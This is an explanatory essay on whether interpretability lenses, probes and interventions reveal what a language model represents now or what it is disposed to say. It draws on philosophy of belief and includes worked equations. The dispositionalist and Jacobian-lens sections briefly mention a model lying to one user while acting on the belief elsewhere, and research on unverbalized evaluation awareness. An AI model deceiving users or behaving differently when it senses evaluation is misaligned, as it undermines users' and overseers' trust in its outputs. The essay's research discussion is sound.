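# Do interpretability methods show what a model is representing now or what it is disposed to output?

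## What is the difference between representing something now and being disposed to say it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms that people can understand. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Researchers in the mechanistic branch of interpretability study the numbers that the network computes to make each prediction. Several methods translate some of these numbers into words or labels. Based on these translations, researchers report that a model "is thinking about" basketball, "believes" a statement to be false, or "intends" to mislead a user.

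Reports from interpretability methods can mean two things. On the occurrent reading, the model is representing certain content at a particular point in a particular run. On the dispositional reading, the model would output or do something under stated conditions, even if those conditions did not hold in the run the researcher examined. Both can be true at once, but neither implies the other, and they require different evidence.

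### Beliefs during sleep

The distinction comes from the philosophy of mind. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, even though they aren't thinking about Paris. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts this with someone who is actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia. The judgment is occurrent, which means it happens at a particular time. The sleeper's belief is dispositional, which means it is inactive but can become active.

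The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses a runner to explain the more general contrast between dispositions and occurrences. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" is true only while she is doing it. The first sentence still requires that she would actually run a six-minute mile under some conditions. Similarly, Harry's dispositional belief that plaid ties are hideous lasts all year, but he has the occurrent belief only when the thought crosses his mind, perhaps twice a year. A common picture of this treats memory as a warehouse. Harry has the dispositional belief as long as a representation with the right content is in storage, and the occurrent belief while he has it out for use in reasoning or planning.

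The warehouse picture assumes that a dispositional belief is a stored item. Other philosophers think belief depends on the pattern of things a believer would do, however the information is stored. Schwitzgebel (2002) develops this idea in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. In his account, a disposition corresponds to a conditional of the form "if condition C holds, object O will, or is likely to, enter state S." For example, salt dissolves if someone puts it in water. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to fit a cluster of such conditionals. The believer would say so in the right circumstances, look in the fridge if she wanted a beer, feel surprised to find none, and conclude that there is beer in the house.

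No single disposition in the cluster is necessary or sufficient for belief. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may tell a thirsty guest that he has none. He still believes it is there, because his denial affects only a narrow range of circumstances and the rest of the pattern holds. Someone who has a good part of the pattern but lacks the rest is an in-between case, and Schwitzgebel considers it a virtue of his account that it does not force a yes-or-no answer about whether that person believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether artificial systems can have beliefs, describes such beings as borderline believers. It also points out that most theories of belief, unlike Schwitzgebel's, do not require conscious experience, so one can use the idea of a behavioural pattern without settling whether a machine feels surprise.

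"Dispositional belief" therefore covers both storing a fact and being ready to speak and act in line with it. People whose memory works and who have nothing to hide usually do both, so we rarely need to separate the two in everyday talk. Researchers have measured a gap between them in language models.

### How a transformer completes a sentence

Almost all large language models are transformers, and a short example shows their relevant parts. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a capable model continues with "basketball".

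The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let each word here be one token, so that "Michael" has position 1, "Jordan" position 2 and "of" position 6. Every position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

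$$h(i, \ell) = h(i, \ell - 1) + \mathrm{attn}(i, \ell) + \mathrm{mlp}(i, \ell)$$

where $h(i, \ell)$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{attn}(i, \ell)$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $\mathrm{mlp}(i, \ell)$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation, as the word is used below, is the vector at one layer and one position during one run.

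Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At a given position, a head can draw only on that position and earlier ones. It computes how much to draw from each, then copies over some of the information there. The MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position 6 into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

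These matrices all consist of weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text, while the model computes new activations for each one.

Every activation at "Jordan" (position 2) is the same whether the sentence continues with "plays the sport of" or "grew up in the state of", because the model cannot use later tokens when computing it.

### Activations and weights

Chalmers suggests in passing, as a rough guide, that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests the same mapping and describes a mechanism for it, again using Michael Jordan as the example.

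In Beckmann's idealized case, an attention head first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of an MLP there responds to the combination of the two names, and so detects the man rather than two common names. The second matrix holds a row of numbers for this feature. When the feature is strongly active, the MLP scales up the row and adds it to the residual stream, and the row points in directions that stand for playing basketball and for the Chicago Bulls. The row is stored in the weights even when the model is processing a text about tax law, so it is a standing disposition, meaning a tendency that holds across many inputs whether or not it is active now. Beckmann notes that training may have formed false associations, and leaves the careful exploration of the mapping to later work.

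Chalmers challenges interpretability researchers to build a thought logging system, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and write out its attitudes over time. His toy log for a chess program records a goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making the move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so the list of beliefs would be endless. One of his remedies is to log only occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments. What goes into the log then depends on where the line between occurrent and dispositional attitudes falls.

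Finding "basketball" in an activation identifies a concept, but Chalmers insists that concepts are not enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, "basketball" at the token "Jordan" could be a loose association with the name rather than a judgment that Jordan plays basketball.

### Where the mapping is too coarse

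Suppose a thought log had to include an entry for position 2. According to Nanda, the model there combines "the current token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael", and its MLPs then look up what the weights hold about Michael Jordan, including basketball and Chicago. No request for a sport has appeared in the text yet, so none of this depends on one. Four tokens later, at "of", the model retrieves the relevant part.

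In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) used individual attention heads to read the residual stream at the last token of a name. For Michael Jordan, one head picked out "basketball" and "NBA", another "USA" and "America", and a third "Chicago" and "Illinois". All of this information was available at the same token, though a question about his sport calls for only a little of it.

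Between "Jordan" and "of", "basketball" is occurrent if everything in the activations is. This is less clear on the warehouse picture, which reserves the term for a representation that someone has taken out of storage *for use in reasoning or planning*. The information has left the weights and is present at an earlier position, but it has not yet been used. The two-way mapping has no category for this. It is better to say that "basketball" is occurrent at "Jordan", in the sense that it is present in this run, and to treat whether it is in use, that is, contributing to the output, as a separate question.

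Even "waiting" may be too strong. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two explanations of why earlier positions hold information that later ones need. Under the first, pre-caching, the model computes features for later tokens even though they are irrelevant to the present one. Under the second, breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token happen to help later as well. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 2 model by fitting a linear map that predicts tokens up to five places ahead from a present activation. Pre-cached features contributed less to the map than features with a direct role in the next prediction, which the paper presents as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. If this carries over to the Jordan sentence, which this work did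 not examine, "basketball" may already have a small effect on the next prediction at position 2, for instance by making certain verbs more likely after an athlete's name. Whether a content is in use therefore depends on which output one has in mind.

The mapping also fails for activations, because a present activation has dispositions of its own. The activation at "Jordan" would push the model towards "basketball" if the text continued with "plays the sport of", and towards "Chicago" if it continued with a question about his team's city. These are the kind of conditionals that Schwitzgebel describes. They hold because of the current vector and the layers that will process it, and they stop holding when the text ends. The weights alone cannot account for them. If a story mentions an invented character, Dana Reyes, who plays handball, the model is then disposed to answer "handball" to a later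 question about her sport, though its weights store nothing about her.

Some methods aim to measure this kind of disposition. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, on average across many contexts. The method deliberately averages out how the current text is using a concept. Anthropic, where the work was done, describes the target in its 2026 summary as what the model "could talk about, if asked", and such content is called verbalizable. The lens therefore describes a present state by what that state would cause in other contexts. As a result, "the model is thinking about basketball" can mean either that the model is representing basketball now or that it is disposed to mention it, and a switch between the two meanings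 can go unnoticed.

### Four claims about Michael Jordan

Someone who says that a model "knows" or "is thinking" that Jordan plays basketball may be making any of these claims:

1. The weights store the fact.
2. "Basketball" is active at the token "Jordan", before the text calls for a sport.
3. The model uses that content to produce its answer.
4. The model would say "basketball" if asked.

A correct answer doesn't establish that a model has stored a fact, because the prompt may have supplied it, as in the story about Dana Reyes, or the model may have guessed. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (2023) addressed guessing in a study of how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team noted that, with three sports to choose from, a model that knew nothing about a thousand athletes would get about 333 of them right. It therefore kept only athletes for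 whom the model put more than 50% probability on the correct sport, which reduces the problem. Better evidence comes from prompts in several wordings that give the athlete's name and no hint of the sport, and better still from changing the weights to see whether the fact changes too. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The researchers had apparently changed only an association from the tower to the city, which is less than the fact that a person would know.

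Showing that "basketball" is active at "Jordan" requires a method that recovers it from the activation at that position. The DeepMind team could read an athlete's sport from the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. The method was still fairly accurate when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. This is also evidence that the weights store the sport, since the name alone does not contain it. Geva and colleagues obtained a broader result in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They translated the activation at the last token of a subject's name into its fifty top-ranked vocabulary items. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of these were words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Strictly, such findings show only that the content can be decoded from the activation. Whether the model itself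 represents that content depends on what makes any state a representation, and philosophers disagree about that.

To test whether a model uses some content, a researcher has to disturb that content and check whether the answer gets worse. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject's name in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. The final position evidently uses something from the name. But the block removes everything attention would have carried over from the name, including Chicago as well as basketball, so it does not isolate the effect of the sport.

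The DeepMind team came closer to showing how the model retrieves the sport. For each attention head at the final token, it replaced the head's output with the output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and let the change affect the logits only by the direct route. Only a few heads had a real effect, and these mostly attended to the last token of the name. The team then replaced all the computation from layer 16 of that token onwards with a simple linear readout built from one such head's weights, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Together these results make a good case that the model reads the sport off the name. They cover only successful recall, because both groups left out prompts on which the model failed.

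The claim that the model would say "basketball" if asked is about its outputs under certain conditions, so the direct way to test it is to set up those conditions and collect the outputs. The choice of conditions matters a great deal. The DeepMind prompts opened with a worked example about golf because this markedly improved the answers. Without an example, the team reports, the model tended to assign considerable probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. The team guesses that the model looks up the sport in much the same way with or without the example, and that the example only tells it what sort of answer to give. If so, a small change of wording can alter what the model would say without changing the stored fact.

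Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap between what a model stores and what it says. Using questions with known answers, they compared how often scores from the model's internal states and scores from its output probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Across three open-weight models, the internal scores revealed more factual knowledge than the output scores, with an average relative gap of 40%. For some questions, the internal scores always ranked the correct answer first, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

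## Can what a state would cause be part of what it represents?

Some theories of representation challenge the separation between representing and saying, which seems natural when a model ranks a correct answer first internally but never says it. Suppose an activation represents basketball *because* it tends to push the model towards saying and inferring things about basketball. Then a researcher who tests what the activation would cause is already testing what it represents, and the occurrent reading looks like a dispositional reading.

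Whether this objection works depends on what gives an internal state its content, and philosophers have two main answers.

### Content from causes, content from effects

On an information theory, a state's content depends on what the state correlates with. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the strict version that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed: under suitable background conditions, a state carries the information that *p* exactly when its presence makes *p* certain, with a probability of 1. Looser versions ask only that the state reduce uncertainty, which mutual information measures:

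$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $Z$ could be an athlete's sport and $h$ an activation. $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the sport without knowing the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. With four equally likely sports, $H(Z)$ is 2 bits. If the activation always identifies the sport, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If it gives no information about the sport, the mutual information is zero.

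Dretske's strict version seems to rule out misrepresentation, because a state that guarantees *p* cannot occur when *p* is false. Dretske therefore ties representation to history. A state represents *p* if it carried the information that *p* when the system finished learning to use the state. If the state later occurs when *p* is false, it misrepresents.

Ruth Millikan's theory also depends on history, and Chalmers lists it among the teleological theories, which rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned. But Millikan isn't a pure information theorist. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that she emphasises the "consumer" of a representation, the part of the system that uses it.

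According to use theories, a state represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If amplifying some unit in a network makes the model talk about cats, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. Chalmers contrasts information, which concerns what is upstream of a state, with use, which concerns what is downstream, and reports a widespread belief that neither is enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has. Theories increasingly appeal to both information and use.

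Interpretability methods divide along the same line. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label, such as the athlete's sport. A good score shows a correlation, so probing relies on information. Causal tracing, which located the fact about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-J, relies almost entirely on use. The researchers first ran the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and restored the original activations one place at a time to find which brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the final token's last layer, which matter for any answer. A use theorist would count this as direct evidence about which activations represent the tower's location, but a strict information theorist would not, because causal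 tracing doesn't measure what those activations correlate with.

### What else a representation might need

Harding combines the two principles and adds a third condition. A pattern of activations, taken over all the inputs in some task, represents a property if it meets these criteria:

- **Information**: the activations bear information about the property. A researcher can test this by finding a probe that predicts the property on inputs it wasn't trained on.
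- **Use**: the system uses that information to perform the task. To test this on a given input, the researcher removes the information from the activation, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation**: it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

The phrase "in the expected way" matters a lot in the Use test. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99%, the researcher has disturbed something else, because "was" is still singular.

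Harding's account includes misrepresentation because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

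Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this last condition, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Another driver whose map is right about the highways but wrong about everything else will do fine by sticking to the highways.

Representing a word as a noun falls far short of believing something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when an internal state that marks sentences as true or false counts as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. *Coherence* means that the marks are logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence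 is rephrased, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false. *Uniformity* means that one way of decoding the marks works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the marks, as it would on beliefs, to work out what to output. For instance, if someone flips the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should start recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

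Herrmann and Levinstein omit Harding's Misrepresentation criterion as redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. They admit that the Use criterion is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so the expected output depends on what else the model is doing.

### Having a power and exercising it

All of these proposals make what a state represents now depend on things outside the current run. This is obvious for use theories, but it is also true of information theories. Harding points out that it makes no sense to ask how much mutual information a single activation vector carries. A vector is informative only as part of a pattern of vectors across many inputs, and relative to some way of decoding them. If the activation at "Jordan" represents basketball, it does so partly because of the activations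 at the names of tennis and baseball players in other runs.

A state can represent something in the current run even if it does so because of what it would cause in other runs. Chalmers mentions that a plus sign means addition because of how a community uses it. Someone who writes "2 + 2" on a napkin at noon has still written a sign for addition at noon, whatever the rest of the community is doing at that moment.

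The same reply works for causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that, in general, nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile. Similarly, an activation can have the power to push the model towards "basketball" without doing so in this run. If its content depends on that power, it has the content now, because it has the power now. A use theorist can therefore accept that the model is currently representing basketball, but it doesn't follow that this representation is contributing to the output.

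Yetman builds this difference into a definition. One condition, *exploitability*, is that the system can adjust its behaviour to a state in a way that fits the state's content. A map meets this condition if its owner can navigate by it, but not if the owner can only use it to soak up spilled milk. A separate condition, *role*, is that the state actually helps cause the behaviour.

Use theories give a state content because of what *that state* would cause, so they don't turn every disposition of a model into something the model is representing. While a model processes a text about tax law, it would still answer "basketball" if someone asked about Jordan's sport. It would do so because of its weights, and there may be no activation at that point that would cause any output about basketball. Even if content is entirely a matter of effects, then, this case fits the dispositional reading and not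 the occurrent one.

The objection does show, however, that on a use theory, inserting an activation into another run and observing the output provides evidence about the activation's content. Dismissing the result as merely dispositional would therefore be a mistake. The experiment still leaves open whether the activation played the same role in its original run. Harding's Use test comes closer to answering that question because it removes the information from the run being studied. The test also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the comparison concerns what the output of that run depended on.

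### If belief is only a pattern of behaviour

The reply assumes that there are internal states with powers, but Schwitzgebel's account of belief doesn't need such states. On his account, there is "no internal chalkboard" on which a belief might be written, and once we know all of someone's relevant dispositions, there is nothing more to learn about what they believe.

Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend. But she is afraid and suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks that while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about the matter, she is in between believing that he smokes and not believing it. If a brain scan found a trace of "my son smokes marijuana" active all day, it might help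 to explain why her dispositions are split, but it wouldn't settle what she believes.

Suppose a probe classifies a statement as false from a model's activations, but the model asserts the statement, relies on it in planning and draws conclusions from it, however the researcher words the question. A thorough dispositionalist would say that the model does not believe the statement to be false, because an internal trace without the matching pattern of behaviour is not a belief. Lying is different, as with Joe and his beer, because a model that denies something to one user but otherwise acts on it can still believe it. The evidence for that belief is the model's behaviour elsewhere.

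That evidence is hard to collect. According to *AI Wellbeing*, many dispositionalists hold that we can't specify the dispositions that go with a belief without mentioning desires, so we have to examine all of a system's behavioural dispositions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collects some of this evidence by testing whether a model's outputs are compatible with an underlying belief state that also predicts its other outputs. The tests cover only one-off decision problems, and the paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the model believes anything.

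Yetman objects that behaviour can't establish whether a system has a representation. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work when she gets a call asking her to collect the children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. A dispositionalist can answer that these methods involve different dispositions, since if one of the right turns were blocked, the habit would fail but the map would not. But this answer works only as far as someone can run the further tests, and examining the system's internals may be quicker. Herrmann and Levinstein chose internal criteria largely for this reason, though they grant that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Their argument that language models provide little behavioural evidence is weaker for language agents,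 which combine a model with a written memory and a planning routine. *AI Wellbeing* describes an agent whose goal of holding a Valentine's Day party explains its conversations over a whole day.

The dispositionalist's challenge undermines the step from "this activation carries the content" to "the model believes it". It does not affect the distinction between having a power and exercising it, which concerns activations rather than beliefs. Schwitzgebel offers his dispositional account as a supplement to representational approaches in cognitive science, so a researcher can keep the claim about the activation and drop the word "belief".

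### Masks and finks

Many philosophers once accepted the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, on which an object is disposed to do Y in condition C if and only if it would do Y if C held. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard view today is that this analysis is false, largely because of two kinds of counterexample.

A disposition is masked when something stops it from manifesting. A glass surrounded by packing material would not break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile.

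A fink is a case in which testing for a disposition changes it. C. B. Martin's 1994 example is a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The conditional "if touched, the wire would conduct electricity" is therefore true, even though the wire is dead while nothing touches it. A device that works in reverse would make a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touched it.

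Both problems arise with language models. When Pythia, without a worked example, leaned towards "his" or "her" instead of a sport, the prompt's wording may have masked a disposition to name the sport. Interventions can also mislead. Yetman gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Removing an activation that contributes to an output may likewise change nothing, because another part of the network does the same job or because later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

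Finks arise when a test supplies what it is meant to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model associates Dana Reyes with handball. Without giving it the story, she asks, "Is Dana Reyes a handball player?" The model may then discuss Reyes's handball career only because the question mentioned handball. Adding a vector for "handball" to the model's activations could have the same effect.

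In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis discussed Martin's case and proposed adding a requirement to the simple analysis. The object must already have an intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the test condition to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property until the device acts, so it correctly counts as dead on the revised analysis. The revision doesn't obviously help with the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break. Other philosophers defend the simple analysis by saying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not simply when struck.

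Lewis's repair gives an experimenter reason to check that whatever produced the response was there before the test, and the defence of the simple analysis gives reason to write out the conditions in full, including what must be absent.

### Which disagreements matter to an experiment

The argument over the packed glass is largely about words, since both sides expect the glass to stay whole in its packing and to break outside it. Some arguments about language models are similar. Suppose researchers can decode "basketball" from the activation at "Jordan", but removing it changes nothing in that run. Suppose also that the same activation would push the model towards "basketball" in other contexts. Two researchers can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the model "represents" basketball in that run, and no further measurement will settle the disagreement. Chalmers takes a similar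 view of "belief". He holds that several notions are close to the ordinary word, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

Other disagreements change what a researcher has to measure. If content depends on what a state correlated with during learning, as Dretske held, the researcher needs evidence about the training data as well as a probe's accuracy on today's prompts. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so tests on that task are enough. For Yetman, a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city, so the researcher has to test many tasks. To show that a model is using some content in a particular run, the researcher has to intervene in that run. Showing that a model believes something, in Schwitzgebel's sense, requires a record of what it says and does in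 many different situations, however accurate the probe is.

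## What quantity does a decoding lens measure?

A decoding lens multiplies one activation by a fixed matrix to produce a ranked list of words. The meaning of a high rank for "basketball" therefore depends on how researchers obtained the matrix, even though the list looks like a record of what the model is representing at that point.

The three main lenses share one formula, apart from a small addition in one of them:

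$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is an activation, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses after its last layer to compute the logits. The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size. The lenses differ in $M$, which replaces all the layers between the activation and the output.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, skips those layers altogether. Its $M$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $h$ unchanged. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream:

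$$h_L = h_\ell + (\text{everything that layers } \ell+1 \text{ to } L \text{ add})$$

The logit lens drops the second term. If it gives "basketball" a value of 0.6 at layer 20, the model would assign "basketball" a 60% probability as the next word if layers 21 onwards added nothing. That condition never holds in a normal run, so even the simplest lens measures a hypothetical output. But this hypothetical involves no computation by later layers, so the lens in effect measures how far the activation already points in the direction that produces "basketball" at the output.

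An activation could also carry information about basketball in some other direction, which later layers then convert, and the logit lens would miss it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that activation statistics differ more when more layers separate the activations, and that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

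### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fitted a correction for each layer. They left the language model's own weights fixed and trained a matrix $A$ and a bias vector $b$, so that the lens decodes $Ah + b$ instead of $h$. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which follows their method, describes the training. $A$ starts as the identity, and training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's:

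$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}) = \sum_w p_{\text{final}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(w)}{p_{\text{lens}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two predictions match, and it grows when the lens gives a low probability to words that have a high probability under the model.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it estimates that output from an intermediate activation. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. It suits their question of how a prediction develops from layer to layer, but not the question of what an activation represents. Suppose a model usually outputs "red" after its activations represent Mars, because the text asks for the planet's colour. The lens will match the output better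 if it translates the Mars activation as "red", even if nothing in the activation represents red yet.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compare the tuned, Jacobian and logit lenses on a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars but which does not name the planet. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The paper describes the tuned lens as tending to "skip ahead" to the output.

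They found a more basic problem in the first third of the network. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there, and almost all of the difference between the two lenses came from the tuned lens's bias vector, which is the same for every activation. The tuned lens therefore predicted the output better than the logit lens mostly because of a correction that did not depend on the current input.

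### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gets its matrix from cause and effect instead of from training. Imagine nudging one number in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then letting the model compute the rest as usual. The final-layer vectors at position $t$ and at every later position will shift slightly. If a nudge of 0.01 shifts some number in a final vector by 0.009, the derivative is 0.9. The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, with one column for each number in the activation and one row for each number in the final vector. The lens uses an average of these tables:

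$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_L(t')$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$. The average covers the nudged positions $t$, the output positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and one thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. It gives one square matrix per layer. Researchers compute it once and can then apply it to any activation:

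$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

A toy model shows how this can change a ranking. Its vocabulary has two words, its activations have two numbers, $W_U$ is the identity, and we can leave out the norm step. Let

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens reads the scores straight from $h$. Word one gets 2 and word two gets 1, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. The Jacobian lens first computes

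$$Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 \\ 0.9 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so word two now ranks first, with 83% to 17%. The first number in the activation is large, and the output stage would read it as word one. But in an average context, raising that number at this layer raises the final score of word two by 0.9 per unit and that of word one by only 0.2. Later layers usually turn this direction into word two.

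The 83% is not the probability that the model will say word two, because the lens multiplies a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change, by the whole activation, and the average mixes effects on the next word with effects on much later words. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, it was further from the model's actual prediction than even the logit lens. They consider this desirable, because they did not design the lens to predict the output.

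### Why average over other contexts?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to verbalize a concept and how the current context uses that concept. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer yes if this athlete played basketball." Strengthening the representation of basketball makes "yes" more likely, so a Jacobian computed on this prompt alone would associate the basketball direction with "yes". On another prompt, the same direction might make "tall" or "Chicago" more likely. Averaging over a thousand prompts should largely cancel these context-specific effects, leaving the tendency to say "basketball".

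The toy model also shows how averaging can hide differences between contexts. Suppose $J$ is the average of two contexts that have the same first row. The second row is $(1.7, 0.5)$ in one context and $(0.1, 0.1)$ in the other, which averages to $(0.9, 0.3)$. With $h = (2, 1)$, word two scores 3.9 in the first context and 0.3 in the second. If the current run is like the second context, the activation favours word one by 0.5 to 0.3, but the lens ranks word two first. The lens correctly measures the activation's average effect across contexts, but that differs from its effect in this run.

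A readout therefore applies a dispositional measure to a present activation. The activation $h$ comes from the run under study, and $J$ comes from a thousand other runs. Similarly, someone might judge a glass to be fragile by analysing its composition and looking up how such glass usually responds to light taps. That judgment depends on both the present composition of this glass and what happened to other glasses.

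The lens partly measures the model's current state. Because $J$ is the same for every text, if "basketball" ranks high at "Jordan" and low at the name of a physicist, the difference must come from the activations. The lens labels that difference with the words that changes in that direction typically promote. A use theorist about representation would count this as evidence of the activation's content, but an information theorist would want to know what the activation correlates with, which $J$ does not measure.

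Researchers describe the readouts in both ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, subtitles its section on the Jacobian lens "Decoding Computational Dispositions". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to find what a direction "disposes the model to say". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the link from readouts to behaviour by measuring how well the probability on chosen groups of words separates the behaviour of interest.

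*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put false statements in a model's prompt and tested whether the model believed them or had only learned to go along with them. It counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the Jacobian lens while the model wrote its answers, and took a low rate to mean that the model was treating the statement as true. But a low rate shows only that the activations did not strongly dispose the model to say such words. The model might still have marked the statement as false in a form that the lens can't read. Even a perfect reading of those activations would cover only a few of the dispositions that make up a belief on an account like Schwitzgebel's.

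### Does a tiny change avoid further processing?

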